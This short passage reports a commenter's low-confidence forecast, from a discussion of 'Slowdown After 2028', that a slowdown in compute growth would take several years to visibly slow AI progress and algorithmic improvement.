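The effects of a slowdown might also take years to appear. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, AI progress will not become obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to make good use of the chips they already have. The commenter guesses, with low confidence, that even a complete halt to new compute and hiring would take two or three years to halve the rate of algorithmic progress.
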